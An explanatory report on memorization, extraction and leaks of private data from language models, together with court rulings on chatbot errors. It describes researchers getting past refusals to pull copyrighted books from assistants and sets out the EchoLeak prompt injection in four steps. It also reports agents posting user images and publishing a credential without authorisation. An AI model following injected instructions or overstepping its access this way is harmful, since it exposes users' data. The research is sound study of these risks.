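*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta and others used for training. The researchers took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book and calculated the probability that a model would produce the second half when given the first. They counted the second half as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. Their main measure, coverage, is the share of a book that lies within these extracted stretches.

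Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. Its coverage of individual books varied widely. It was under 0.4% for the novel *Sandman Slim*, about 96% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and nearly complete for *1984*. For 43% of *Harry Potter*, the model had at least a 50% chance of producing the next 50 tokens when given the preceding text, so a user could expect to get them within about two attempts.

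For most of the 200 books, coverage was below 2%. The researchers picked 100 of the books at random and chose the other 100 to include many popular titles. Popular books tended to have higher coverage, so the share of barely memorized books is probably even larger in Books3 as a whole.

Extracting a book in 50-token pieces requires already having much of it. The researchers therefore also gave Llama 3.1 70B just the start of the first sentence of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output. Their program inserted the next chapter heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, which they describe as an extreme case. Courts have to decide whether such a model is a copy of the book.

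Coverage differed widely between models of similar size. For *The Alchemist*, it was 49% for Llama 3.1 70B but about 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Longer prompts also raised Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, from about 12.5% with 50 tokens to nearly 80% with 800. A low figure from the standard test therefore doesn't show that a model has stored little of a book.

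### Books from public assistants

Open models let researchers calculate probabilities directly and control how the model chooses each token. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) could do neither when they tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models*. They gave each model a short piece of a book's opening, asked it to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more without supplying any further text from the book.

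They measured success by near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall. Software finds stretches where the output and the book have the same words in the same order, and joins stretches separated by only a few words. After that, it discards any stretch with fewer than 100 matching words and divides the number of matching words left by the number of words in the book. Suppose the output for a 1,000-word story has one matching stretch of 300 words and ten scattered ones of 20 words each. The nv-recall is 30%, not 50%, because the short stretches don't count.

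The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | nv-recall | Longest stretch | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude and GPT-4.1 at first refused to continue the text, so the researchers had to overcome some safeguards. Gemini and Grok complied with the first request. GPT-4.1 produced about 3,200 words of the book, then refused to continue after the first chapter. Its 4.0% figure therefore reflects its safeguards more than how much it had memorized.

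These figures can't be used to rank the four models, because the researchers used different settings for each and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. *Harry Potter* was also an unusually easy target. The researchers tried 13 books, most of which they chose because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them well, and most runs still recovered 10% or less. Claude was the exception, producing over 94% of four books, two of them still in copyright. Even a low percentage can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok was about 3,700 words.

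As a check, Ahmed and colleagues tested the models on a novel published in July 2025, after the training data for all four ended. None could continue even its opening, so the long matches are very unlikely to be lucky guesses. Newer models have replaced all four, so the percentages are evidence of what safeguards failed to stop in 2025, but not of what today's assistants would reproduce.

### Memory or a good guess?

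A model can sometimes complete a sentence correctly without having seen it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, argue that a passage counts as memorized only if the model assigns it a much higher probability than comparable text from outside its training data. In an extreme example, they asked a model to repeat passages included in the prompt. It repeated training text and new text equally well, so its success with the training text was no evidence of memorization.

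A more realistic comparison used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before OLMo 2 32B's training cutoff and 5,000 from the following year. When the model had to produce the next ten tokens, it succeeded with 7.54% of the older passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones. About a quarter of the apparent extraction could therefore have been ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, it succeeded with 0.74% of the older passages and one of the newer ones, which contained text from before the cutoff.

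The comparison can also set a threshold for individual passages. Suppose a researcher has 999 passages from outside the training data and will accept a 1% risk of wrongly calling a passage memorized. She ranks the 999 by the probability the model assigns them and uses the tenth-highest probability as the threshold. A new passage from outside the training data would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so its chance of exceeding the threshold would be 10 in 1,000, or 1%. This guarantee holds only if the two sets of passages are comparable.

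The argument weakens studies that relied on short matches without such a comparison, or whose prompts gave away part of the answer. It also weakens a method in which researchers search for any short prompt that makes the model produce a chosen sentence. The method got Llama 2 13B to produce a famous quotation by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but Cooper and colleagues then got the same model to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained.

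The main book results hold up well. The 2025 study used 50-token continuations and had already checked them against books that Llama couldn't have seen. Ahmed and colleagues counted only stretches with at least 100 matching words. A proper comparison can increase the estimate of what a model has memorized, because the usual threshold of 0.1% is very cautious.

To show this, Cooper and colleagues paired books from Llama's training data with newer books by the same authors, such as *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They first removed quotations from older works such as Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*.

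Much of this text is impossible to extract in practice, so the relevant figure for the risk of a leak is the smaller amount that can be extracted. The highest threshold for any of the books was a probability of 10⁻²¹. At 1,000 attempts a second, extracting a passage with that probability would take nearly seven times the age of the universe for 95% confidence. With 100,000 attempts per passage, an attacker could extract about 12% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or 19% if near matches count. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the comparison and someone could obtain it with a realistic number of attempts.

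### From famous books to personal data

Results for famous books are a poor guide to how often a model reveals a stranger's phone number. People quote *Harry Potter* all over the web, so a model probably sees many of its sentences repeatedly during training, while most people's contact details appear on very few pages. The book results show that a large model can store and repeat a long text, but they don't measure how often this happens with text that appears once or twice. *Sandman Slim* is probably a better comparison, and the models reproduced almost none of it.

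Personal data could still be easier to extract than an obscure novel, because an attacker needs only a short string rather than 50 tokens of prose. Contact details also often appear in email signatures or at the top of code, which people copy from one file to another. A phone number that seems rare may therefore appear many times in the training data.

A short match can also be strong evidence if the text is hard to predict. Ten tokens of an encyclopedia article can be easy to predict, but the digits of a phone number usually aren't. If the prompt gave the area code and the model generated the other seven digits at random, the chance of a match in 32 attempts would be about three in a million. An exact match is therefore strong evidence of memorization, unless the prompt contains a similar number.

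### Tests on personal data

*Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) reports one of the most direct measurements. Maricato took 300 documents containing an email address and 200 containing a phone number from the Pile, the public data set used to train the Pythia models. He gave each model the text just before the address or number and sampled 32 continuations. To exclude strings that a model produces in any context, such as very common addresses, he repeated the test with unrelated text and discounted anything that also appeared there.

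Pythia 6.9B reproduced the exact email address or phone number for 83 of the 500 documents (16.6%). The rate was 21.3% for email addresses and 9.5% for phone numbers. The rate was about three times as high in code (35.8%) as in ordinary prose (12.1%). The smallest model tested, with 410 million parameters, reproduced 5.6%.

These rates apply to an attacker who already has the text right before the missing detail. Maricato also doesn't report how often each address or number appeared in the training data, so we can't tell the rate for details that appeared only once.

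A low average score can hide such leaks. Maricato also tried to work out from the models' output which documents had been in the training data. The output added no significant information to what simple software could infer from the documents alone. A firm that ran only this kind of test might conclude that its model leaked nothing, even though the model could reproduce dozens of people's details.

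Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*. They tested the mGPT models in 32 languages, prompting them with the 100 tokens before each email address or phone number. The largest model completed 1.08% of the addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. In most of these cases, the prompt already contained most of the answer. If a page gives someone's name, for example, a model can often guess an address that follows the pattern firstname.lastname. Many of the successful phone prompts included a fax number that differed from the phone number by only a digit or two.

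When the researchers counted only prompts with weaker clues, the success rate fell almost to zero in every language. With strong clues, the models could also complete addresses that weren't in their training data. Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies substantially overestimated how much personal data models memorize.

The two studies' rates differ widely partly because Maricato's models had 32 attempts at each detail, while mGPT had one. The models and training texts were also different. But the criticism does apply to Maricato's email figure, because his check with unrelated text doesn't rule out that the models guessed addresses from names in the original prompts. His phone figure is harder to explain by guessing, though some of those documents may have contained similar fax numbers.

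Luo and colleagues' near-zero rate may be too low as a measure of memorization, because a model can memorize an address that is also easy to guess. A test on phone numbers that excluded prompts with similar numbers and gave the model many attempts would settle much of the disagreement.

A correctly guessed address exposes the victim as much as a memorized one does, but an attacker who doesn't know which guesses are correct has learned much less. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) notes that a model asked to continue "please send an email to" nearly always writes something that looks like an address, even if no such address exists, so it counts only addresses in the training data. In one test, the researchers gave GPT-J-6B a blank email header 5,000 times. The replies contained an average of 374 different addresses from the emails of Enron, the bankrupt energy company, which were part of the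 model's training data.

This attack requires no knowledge of any victim, but the attacker can't choose whose address comes out. Luo and colleagues had less success when they simply asked the mGPT models to list personal email addresses or phone numbers, as fewer than 1% of the results were real.

### Models fine-tuned on private text

Companies often fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller collection of their own text. The model may go through this text several times, so it is trained repeatedly even on a detail that appears only once. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) fine-tuned models on 10,000 Enron emails, going through them five times. When given the beginnings of passages from these emails, Llama 2 7B produced 35.9% of the email addresses in the rest of those passages.

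The 35.9% rate is high, but the researchers pooled the output from all the passages, so an address counted even if the model produced it in the wrong place. The rate is therefore not the share of individual emails that the model completed correctly. Many Enron addresses are also easier to guess because they consist of an employee's first and last names.

The attacker's knowledge can change which kind of model looks safer. Diffusion language models fill in blanks anywhere in a text, whereas ordinary models write from left to right. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, found that diffusion models leaked much less personal data than ordinary ones when both saw only the preceding text. Wang and Asokan gave a diffusion model, LLaDA-8B, the text on both sides of each missing address, and it recovered 40.5% of the addresses. An attacker might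 have such text if a court had released the emails with personal details blacked out. The ordinary model still recovered more of them when a more elaborate attack also used the text after the missing address.

A firm can't reliably tell which personal details a fine-tuned model will leak just by counting how often each one appears in the training data. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that repetition explained less than 24% of the variation in which details the researchers could extract. Details in document headers were among the most frequent, but the models memorized them only when the researchers made each training adjustment about ten times larger. This may be because the headers were irrelevant to the task.

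Most of these tests count any real address or number as a success, but a disclosure can be far more harmful if it links a particular person to a secret. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) tests whether an attacker can recover such links from models fine-tuned on medical questions and answers. In one version, the attacker knows a patient's symptoms and tries to recover the patient's personal details. The attack counts as a success if the right detail is among 50 candidates, a list short enough for many attackers to check.

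The rates for contact details may not apply to medical records or bank details. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) tested email addresses, phone numbers and Twitter handles, and it warns against using its results to estimate leaks of health, financial or government data. People often publish their contact details on purpose and in standard formats, which they rarely do with a diagnosis or an account number.

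## Documented leaks from deployed systems

The leaks that companies and regulators have confirmed nearly always involved data stored outside the model, such as in a message database, a log or a folder of test samples, although researchers can also recover training text from a model's weights. News reports use "leak" both for cases where the data only reached a company that shouldn't have had it and for cases where thieves were trying out stolen credentials within hours.

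### Private messages in a chatbot's replies

The best-known case of a chatbot repeating private data is Lee Luda, which had the persona of a 20-year-old student. Scatter Lab, a South Korean start-up, launched it on Facebook Messenger in December 2020, and about 750,000 people talked to it within three weeks. Some users noticed what looked like real people's names and addresses in its replies. Scatter Lab had built the chatbot with messages from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. People had submitted these messages to Scatter Lab's other apps, one of which analysed couples' conversations for signs of affection. The company took Lee Luda offline in January 2021 and acknowledged that its automatic filter had missed some names.

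In April 2021 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission imposed penalties of 103.3 million won (about $93,000) on Scatter Lab. It found that the company had used 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 people without removing or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. The apps' terms mentioned the development of new services, but the commission decided that logging in under those terms didn't count as consent to the use of messages for a chatbot. The other people in the conversations might never have seen the terms.

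The chatbot Lee Luda chose its replies from a database of about 100 million sentences that women in their twenties had written, so it could repeat a private detail without having stored it in a model's weights. The case is therefore not evidence of memorization, though it is often cited as a leak of training data.

No company or regulator seems to have confirmed a later case in which ordinary users received private training data from a model's weights. Reports that look like one usually have another plausible explanation. In June 2025, *The Guardian* described a man who asked WhatsApp's AI assistant for a train company's helpline and got a stranger's mobile number. Meta replied that the number was on a public website and had the same first five digits as the helpline. The assistant may have memorized the number or made up one that happened to be real.

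In January 2024, an Ars Technica reader found unfamiliar conversations in his ChatGPT history that included log-in details for a pharmacy's computer system. OpenAI concluded that someone had taken over his account and used it for those conversations, though the reader doubted this.

Accidental leaks of private details are probably rare, because the extraction tests with the highest success rates gave the model the text right next to the missing detail, which ordinary users seldom have. But the lack of confirmed cases doesn't prove that such leaks never happen, since people whose details are leaked may never find out.

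### Images from OpenAI's training systems

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which its agents had posted to image-hosting sites images that people had uploaded to ChatGPT. The agents did so without the company's knowledge, according to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents posted user images online in error* (2026).

The affected users had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data, according to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*. Some reports say, less exactly, that the users had agreed to it. Most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default (Barrett, 2026, *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*), so someone who never opened the settings could be among those affected. OpenAI excludes business customers' data unless an administrator opts in.

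The images had been through an anonymisation step. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that OpenAI removes account details and then uses a version of its Privacy Filter to strip out names, contact details and account numbers. OpenAI says it can't link the images to accounts. If so, it presumably can't notify the affected users.

A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, cites three people familiar with OpenAI's practices who said that personal information might remain after anonymisation. Removing the account details from a photo, for example, doesn't remove the face in it.

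The links to the images were unlisted, so strangers were less likely to come across them. By the time of the announcement, the hosting companies had removed most of the images, and OpenAI was still trying to have the rest removed.

OpenAI declined to say whether the images showed real people or were AI-generated, or when its agents had posted them. It said the agents posted them before it added safeguards following a security breach it had announced in July, so some of the images may have been online for weeks before the public heard about them. The total may rise, because OpenAI expects its review of the agents' activity to take months.

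A count of 53 images gives little idea of the harm. Fifty-three generated cartoons would matter less than one photograph of somebody's passport.

### Prompts, logs and settings

Users can leak confidential data through their own prompts, without an attacker. In March 2023, about three weeks after Samsung's semiconductor division let its staff use ChatGPT, the Korean press reported that employees had entered confidential material three times. Two pasted in source code, and a third submitted the contents of a meeting to get minutes. Samsung later banned ChatGPT and similar tools on company devices. There is no public evidence that the material reached anyone outside OpenAI, but Samsung could no longer control what happened to it.

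On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced this to a bug in open-source software that fetched user data from a database. Requests and answers travelled in order along shared connections. If someone cancelled a request at the wrong moment, its answer stayed in the queue, and the next user of that connection could receive it. During one nine-hour period, the bug may also have exposed the names, email addresses, payment addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of active ChatGPT Plus subscribers. The bug could have affected other services that used the same software, such as online shops.

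People can also publish their own chats without realising it. In July 2025 the magazine *Fast Company* found nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. Users had created a link to share each chat and ticked a box that let it appear in searches. Some of the chats contained intimate details, so those users had probably misunderstood the box. OpenAI soon withdrew it. The following month *Forbes* reported that Google had indexed over 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok, whose developer, xAI, had published shared chats without offering users that choice. These findings cover only chats that people shared, and unshared chats may be more private on average.

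In October 2026, 17.6 million files were exposed at 302.ai, a service that sells access to many companies' models. Over 144,000 of them, less than 1%, were chat logs, so the total is a poor guide to how many conversations outsiders could have read. The exposure does not show that anyone actually read the files.

A single prompt may pass through several companies. Notion, a workplace app for notes and documents, sent some of its users' AI chats to Fireworks AI, an inference provider (a company that runs models for others). Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* that attackers broke into a cloud company hosting Fireworks' development machines on 23 October 2026 and reached those machines the next day. Fireworks had promised Notion by contract not to keep any data, but Notion found during its investigation that Fireworks had kept some.

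Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) describes a breach that was worse than first reported. On 2 November Fireworks told Notion that a small set of data had been stolen, which turned out to contain only synthetic test data. Four days later Fireworks warned that the attackers might also have accessed customer data. On 9 November Notion contacted the affected customers, who made up less than 1% of its workspaces.

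Most of the stolen chats had no label showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from, but a chat can still identify its author if it mentions a name or an employer. Notion advised affected customers to replace any passwords they had pasted into its assistant.

Another inference provider, Together AI, leaked customer prompts that it had collected for software testing. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that one of the company's coding agents published a credential in a public code repository. Someone used the credential to access a private data store and download samples of the prompts, mostly from four days in June and July. The samples included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

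In November 2026 an attacker used a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running models, to get into the servers of NEAR AI, which sells private access to models. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attacker downloaded account details for about 100 users and the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 agents. On one day the attacker could also have seen requests as a server processed them, including requests in the company's confidential mode. Not storing those requests wouldn't have protected them, because the server had to read them to answer.

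### Retrieved documents and agents

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's own emails and documents. The attack, which Aim called EchoLeak, had four steps:

1. The attacker sent an employee an email with instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were for the employee so that Microsoft's filter wouldn't recognise them.
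2. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it retrieved the email along with internal documents.
3. Following the instructions, Copilot put sensitive text from those documents into the web address of an image.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image and so sent the address, with the text in it, out of the company.

EchoLeak didn't require the employee to click on anything. It met all three conditions that Mireshghallah and Li list: private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that a widely used assistant could leak documents in this way, but not that any company lost data through it.

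Mills quotes Conrad Stosz of the research organisation Transluce, who considers it "certainly plausible" that a company's agent could reveal sensitive information while carrying out an employee's request, without instructions from an attacker. Agents did leak the images from ChatGPT and the prompts from Together, but in both cases they were doing internal work for an AI company, so these leaks are weak evidence about how often a customer's agent sends an email to the wrong person.

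### Two million prompts with planted secrets

Companies can disclose only the leaks they know about. To look for others, HD Moore, chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, ran a large field experiment with canaries, unique fake secrets planted so that any later use reveals a leak. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports evidence of breaches at three providers, as well as stolen prompts and ignored privacy settings.

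From July to November 2026, the team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained web links and credentials found in no other prompt, including keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The keys worked, but they belonged to empty accounts that logged every attempt to use them. Because the secrets were unique, the team could trace an attempt to a specific prompt, model, route and privacy setting (KBY Technologies, *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*).

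The privacy setting matters because many providers offer Zero Data Retention, under which they are not supposed to routinely store a prompt after processing it. The route a request takes also matters, since many customers use a router, such as OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of many inference providers, and some providers pass it on again.

To trace the routes, the team included links to images on its own server, which recorded the address of any system that opened them. It also sent slightly faulty requests. Each router along the way wrapped the resulting error message in its own, which exposed the chain of companies involved. The team traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

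The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the three breaches, the earliest of which began in mid-July. None of the providers knew until the researchers told them. The largest breach involved a couple of hundred AWS keys. The researchers had sent each key once, to a single provider, during a few short periods in late October. Attackers stole every request from those periods and tested some keys within hours. They searched the accounts for more secrets, tried to add their own users so they could return, and made tens of thousands of requests to AWS.

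The same attacker appears to have broken into two of the providers, because a single rented server used secrets from both at almost the same time. In the two smaller breaches, some of the stolen requests had the Zero Data Retention setting.

Sellers on an online marketplace for inference read customers' prompts without breaking in, by offering models at the lowest price and turning on request logging. One person, using a home internet connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. The same computer tested a key that the team had sent through a different router. The router's operator had been forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers, and has since told Dragos that it stopped.

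Dragos also found that a Chinese AI lab, which it doesn't name, had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. It opened them in about two-thirds of the requests marked Zero Data Retention or "no data collection", so there is no sign that the settings helped. The lab also opened links in prompts sent to its models through American hosting companies.

After the report, OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) states that some of these endpoints lost the label as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of violations. The findings didn't show a breach of OpenRouter itself.

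### How far the canary evidence goes

An attempt to use a key that appeared in only one prompt is very strong evidence that a person or program had read the prompt. The experiment doesn't need a control group to show this, because the chance of guessing a long random key is negligible. It also avoids the main weakness of incident reports, which is that the victim has to notice the leak.

Some uses of a canary could be innocent, since a provider's security software might open a link to check for malware, or test whether a key is live to warn its owner. But a security check doesn't require creating new users in someone else's account, so the attacks on the AWS accounts are hard to explain as anything but theft.

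The evidence about opened links is more ambiguous. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes a notice that MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, published on 24 November in response to OpenRouter's announcement. MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including ones marked Zero Data Retention, stored the links in security logs and automatically opened some of them. Apart from the opening of the links, it reported no sign in the requests it checked that outsiders had obtained prompts or responses. Dragos hasn't named the Chinese lab in its case, so the two cases may or may not be the same.

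Automatic scanning wouldn't fully explain one of Dragos's observations. Twenty-four days after the team sent a prompt, someone posted the secret link it contained in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. The people in the chat may have been investigating Dragos's complaint, but Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so they must have got the rest from a stored copy. The Hacker News describes this as a copy of the full prompt, but the link alone shows only that someone kept part of the prompt for more than three weeks, possibly in a security log that contained only links.

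How the attackers got in is also partly inferred. Some of the keys stolen in the largest breach came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos takes this to mean that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. KBY Technologies points out that this interpretation is unconfirmed, but that if it is right, a retention setting couldn't have protected the requests.

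The theft of real customers' prompts is another inference, though a strong one. Constantin (2026) notes in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the providers processed the fake prompts alongside real ones. An attacker copying traffic would have had no obvious way to take only the fakes. But the experiment can't show how many customers lost data or what their prompts contained.

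The results also cannot be turned into a general rate of theft. At one provider the attackers took everything for short periods, and at most others the team detected no theft, so the overall average of about one in 10,000 (a couple of hundred stolen keys out of two million prompts) describes neither case. A usable rate would require knowing how many prompts went to each provider and when.

The experiment is least informative about the large laboratories. If none of the canaries sent to a laboratory were triggered, that would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a thief might steal prompts and never try the keys. Suppose the team sent 10,000 prompts to one laboratory, spread evenly over 120 days, and an attacker copied all its traffic for one day. The attacker would get about 83 canaries. If thieves try only one stolen key in 50, there would still be a 19% chance that none of the 83 keys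 would be tried and the breach would go undetected. An attacker who wanted business secrets and ignored AWS keys could go undetected for much longer.

Dragos recorded one large American provider returning to a secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service. Search services routinely open links, so the first visit proves little. The later visits show that the provider kept the link, but not that staff read the prompt or that anyone stole it.

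Dragos sells security services and so benefits from alarming findings. It also hasn't named the breached providers, which makes its account harder to check. However, OpenRouter investigated and took costly action, and Together's disclosure confirms that the data stolen by at least one thief included researchers' decoys. The basic finding that outsiders read prompts at several inference providers seems well supported.

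### What people tell assistants

The damage from a stolen log depends on what people type. Surveys suggest that many employees share confidential material. Cisco's *2024 Data Privacy Benchmark Study* surveyed 2,600 privacy and security professionals in 12 countries, and a 2024 survey by the National Cybersecurity Alliance and the firm CybSafe covered about 7,000 members of the public. Other evidence comes from software that monitors employees' computers. In 2023, Cyberhaven, which sells such software, published figures for its customers' 1.6 million workers, and Harmonic Security later examined prompts from the end of 2024.

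| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Professionals who said they had entered non-public company information | 48% |
| National Cybersecurity Alliance | Employees who said they shared sensitive work information without their employer's knowledge | 38% |
| Cyberhaven | All employees who had pasted confidential data into ChatGPT at least once | 4.7% |
| Harmonic Security | Prompts that contained sensitive data | 8.5% |

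The 4.7% that Cyberhaven's software detected is far below the survey figures because it is a share of all workers, only 10.8% of whom had used ChatGPT at work. Among those who had, about 44% had pasted in confidential data, which is close to the share who admit to it in surveys.

Harmonic's figure is also compatible with the surveys, because it is a share of prompts, not people. If 8.5% of prompts contain sensitive data and those prompts are spread randomly among users, someone who sends 20 prompts has an 83% chance of including sensitive data at least once. A few people probably send many of the sensitive prompts, so the share of people who include sensitive data at least once would be lower than 83%.

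The four sets of figures agree only roughly. "Non-public" can describe anything from a lunch menu to an unannounced merger, and people may not admit to breaking their employer's rules. The software makers decide what counts as sensitive and sell products to block it, so they have a reason to define it broadly. All four sets also predate the agents that now read whole mailboxes, through which a user may share a document without pasting anything.

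Studies of real conversations can show why people disclose personal information. For *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues analysed chats from WildChat, a dataset of conversations that users let researchers collect in return for free access to OpenAI's models. Personally identifiable information appeared in 48% of the translation tasks and 16% of the code-editing tasks. Someone who wants a letter translated may paste in all of it, including the sender's name and address, without thinking of this as disclosure. A survey that asks people whether they have shared sensitive information could easily miss such cases.

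The researchers also found that software for detecting names and numbers misses some sensitive material, because people discussed subjects such as their sexual preferences and drug use without giving any obvious identifier. WildChat's users may not be typical. Some may have held back because researchers were collecting their chats, and others may have chosen the service because it didn't require an account in their own name.

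Much of the information in such logs is about people other than the user. Someone who has never used an assistant may have their address in a letter that a stranger asked it to translate, or their medical history in a relative's request for advice. They can't opt out of training or delete the conversation, and a company that notifies its users of a breach may have no way to reach them.

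## Court rulings and regulators' decisions

Legal findings have one advantage over fraud reports and news stories, which is that the losing side had a reason and a chance to challenge the evidence. How thoroughly the evidence was tested depends on the stage of the case. A complaint is one side's account. When a US judge refuses to dismiss a lawsuit, she assumes for the moment that the claimant's facts are true. An interim injunction requires credible evidence but not full proof. Even a large number of final judgments would not show how often chatbots cause harm.

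### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's liability for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but Air Canada didn't accept claims after travel.

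Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was inaccurate or misleading, that the airline had been careless, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss. The tribunal accepted all five points. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what a chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.

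Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 and would have paid C$979.48 at the reduced fare, so the damages were C$650.88.

Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never submitted them, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a company can exclude this liability in its terms. The airline didn't explain how the chatbot worked either. The conversation took place on 11 November 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and may not have involved a language model. The case is therefore weak evidence about hallucination, though it is good evidence about who is responsible for a chatbot's errors.

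### Defamation in the United States

Mark Walters, an American radio host, lost his defamation case against OpenAI in Georgia in May 2025. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit, and it falsely stated that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court gave three reasons for its ruling, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog, which quotes the order at length.

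1. Meaning: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. Riehl had seen repeated warnings, knew that ChatGPT invented things, and established within 90 minutes that this claim was false.
2. Fault: Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. He was also a public figure, so the US Constitution required him to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made great efforts to reduce errors, and Walters didn't rebut this.
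3. Damage: Walters conceded that he had suffered none.

Walters argued that releasing a product known to hallucinate was negligent. The court replied that accepting this argument would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful the company had been. But a court would judge that care against the industry standard, and Goldman's blog points out that a developer as large as OpenAI largely sets that standard.

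The reasoning about warnings may not extend to readers who know less than Riehl did. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, suggests that this reasoning will become harder to defend as people trust assistants more. She expects a similar claim in England would also be hard to win, but mainly because English law requires serious harm to reputation and the statement's only reader didn't believe it.

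Two lawsuits against Google involve facts that were absent in Walters. The Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) concerns 22 statements that Google's AI tools generated about Robert Starbuck, an activist and filmmaker, between August and October 2025. They included claims that he had been accused of rape and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google doesn't contend that the statements are true. Starbuck had complained publicly about earlier falsehoods in 2023 and 2024, and had written to Google's legal department twice in the weeks before the first of the 22 statements.

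In July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss Starbuck's case against Google. If the people responsible at Google knew of the falsehoods and could have stopped them, their failure to act could be evidence of actual malice. Starbuck will eventually have to prove that those people knew and could have acted, and the contents of his letters aren't yet in evidence. The judge also declined to consider Google's warnings, because the record didn't show which users had seen them or how they were worded.

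A ruling at this stage establishes little, as Starbuck's audience figure shows. He alleges that the false statements reached 2,843,917 users, a number he got from Google's AI itself. Google objected that he was treating the tool as reliable only when it suited him. The judge allowed the figure because it was possible, which is all that Delaware requires of a complaint. The number could easily be another hallucination, since assistants don't normally have access to records of other people's conversations.

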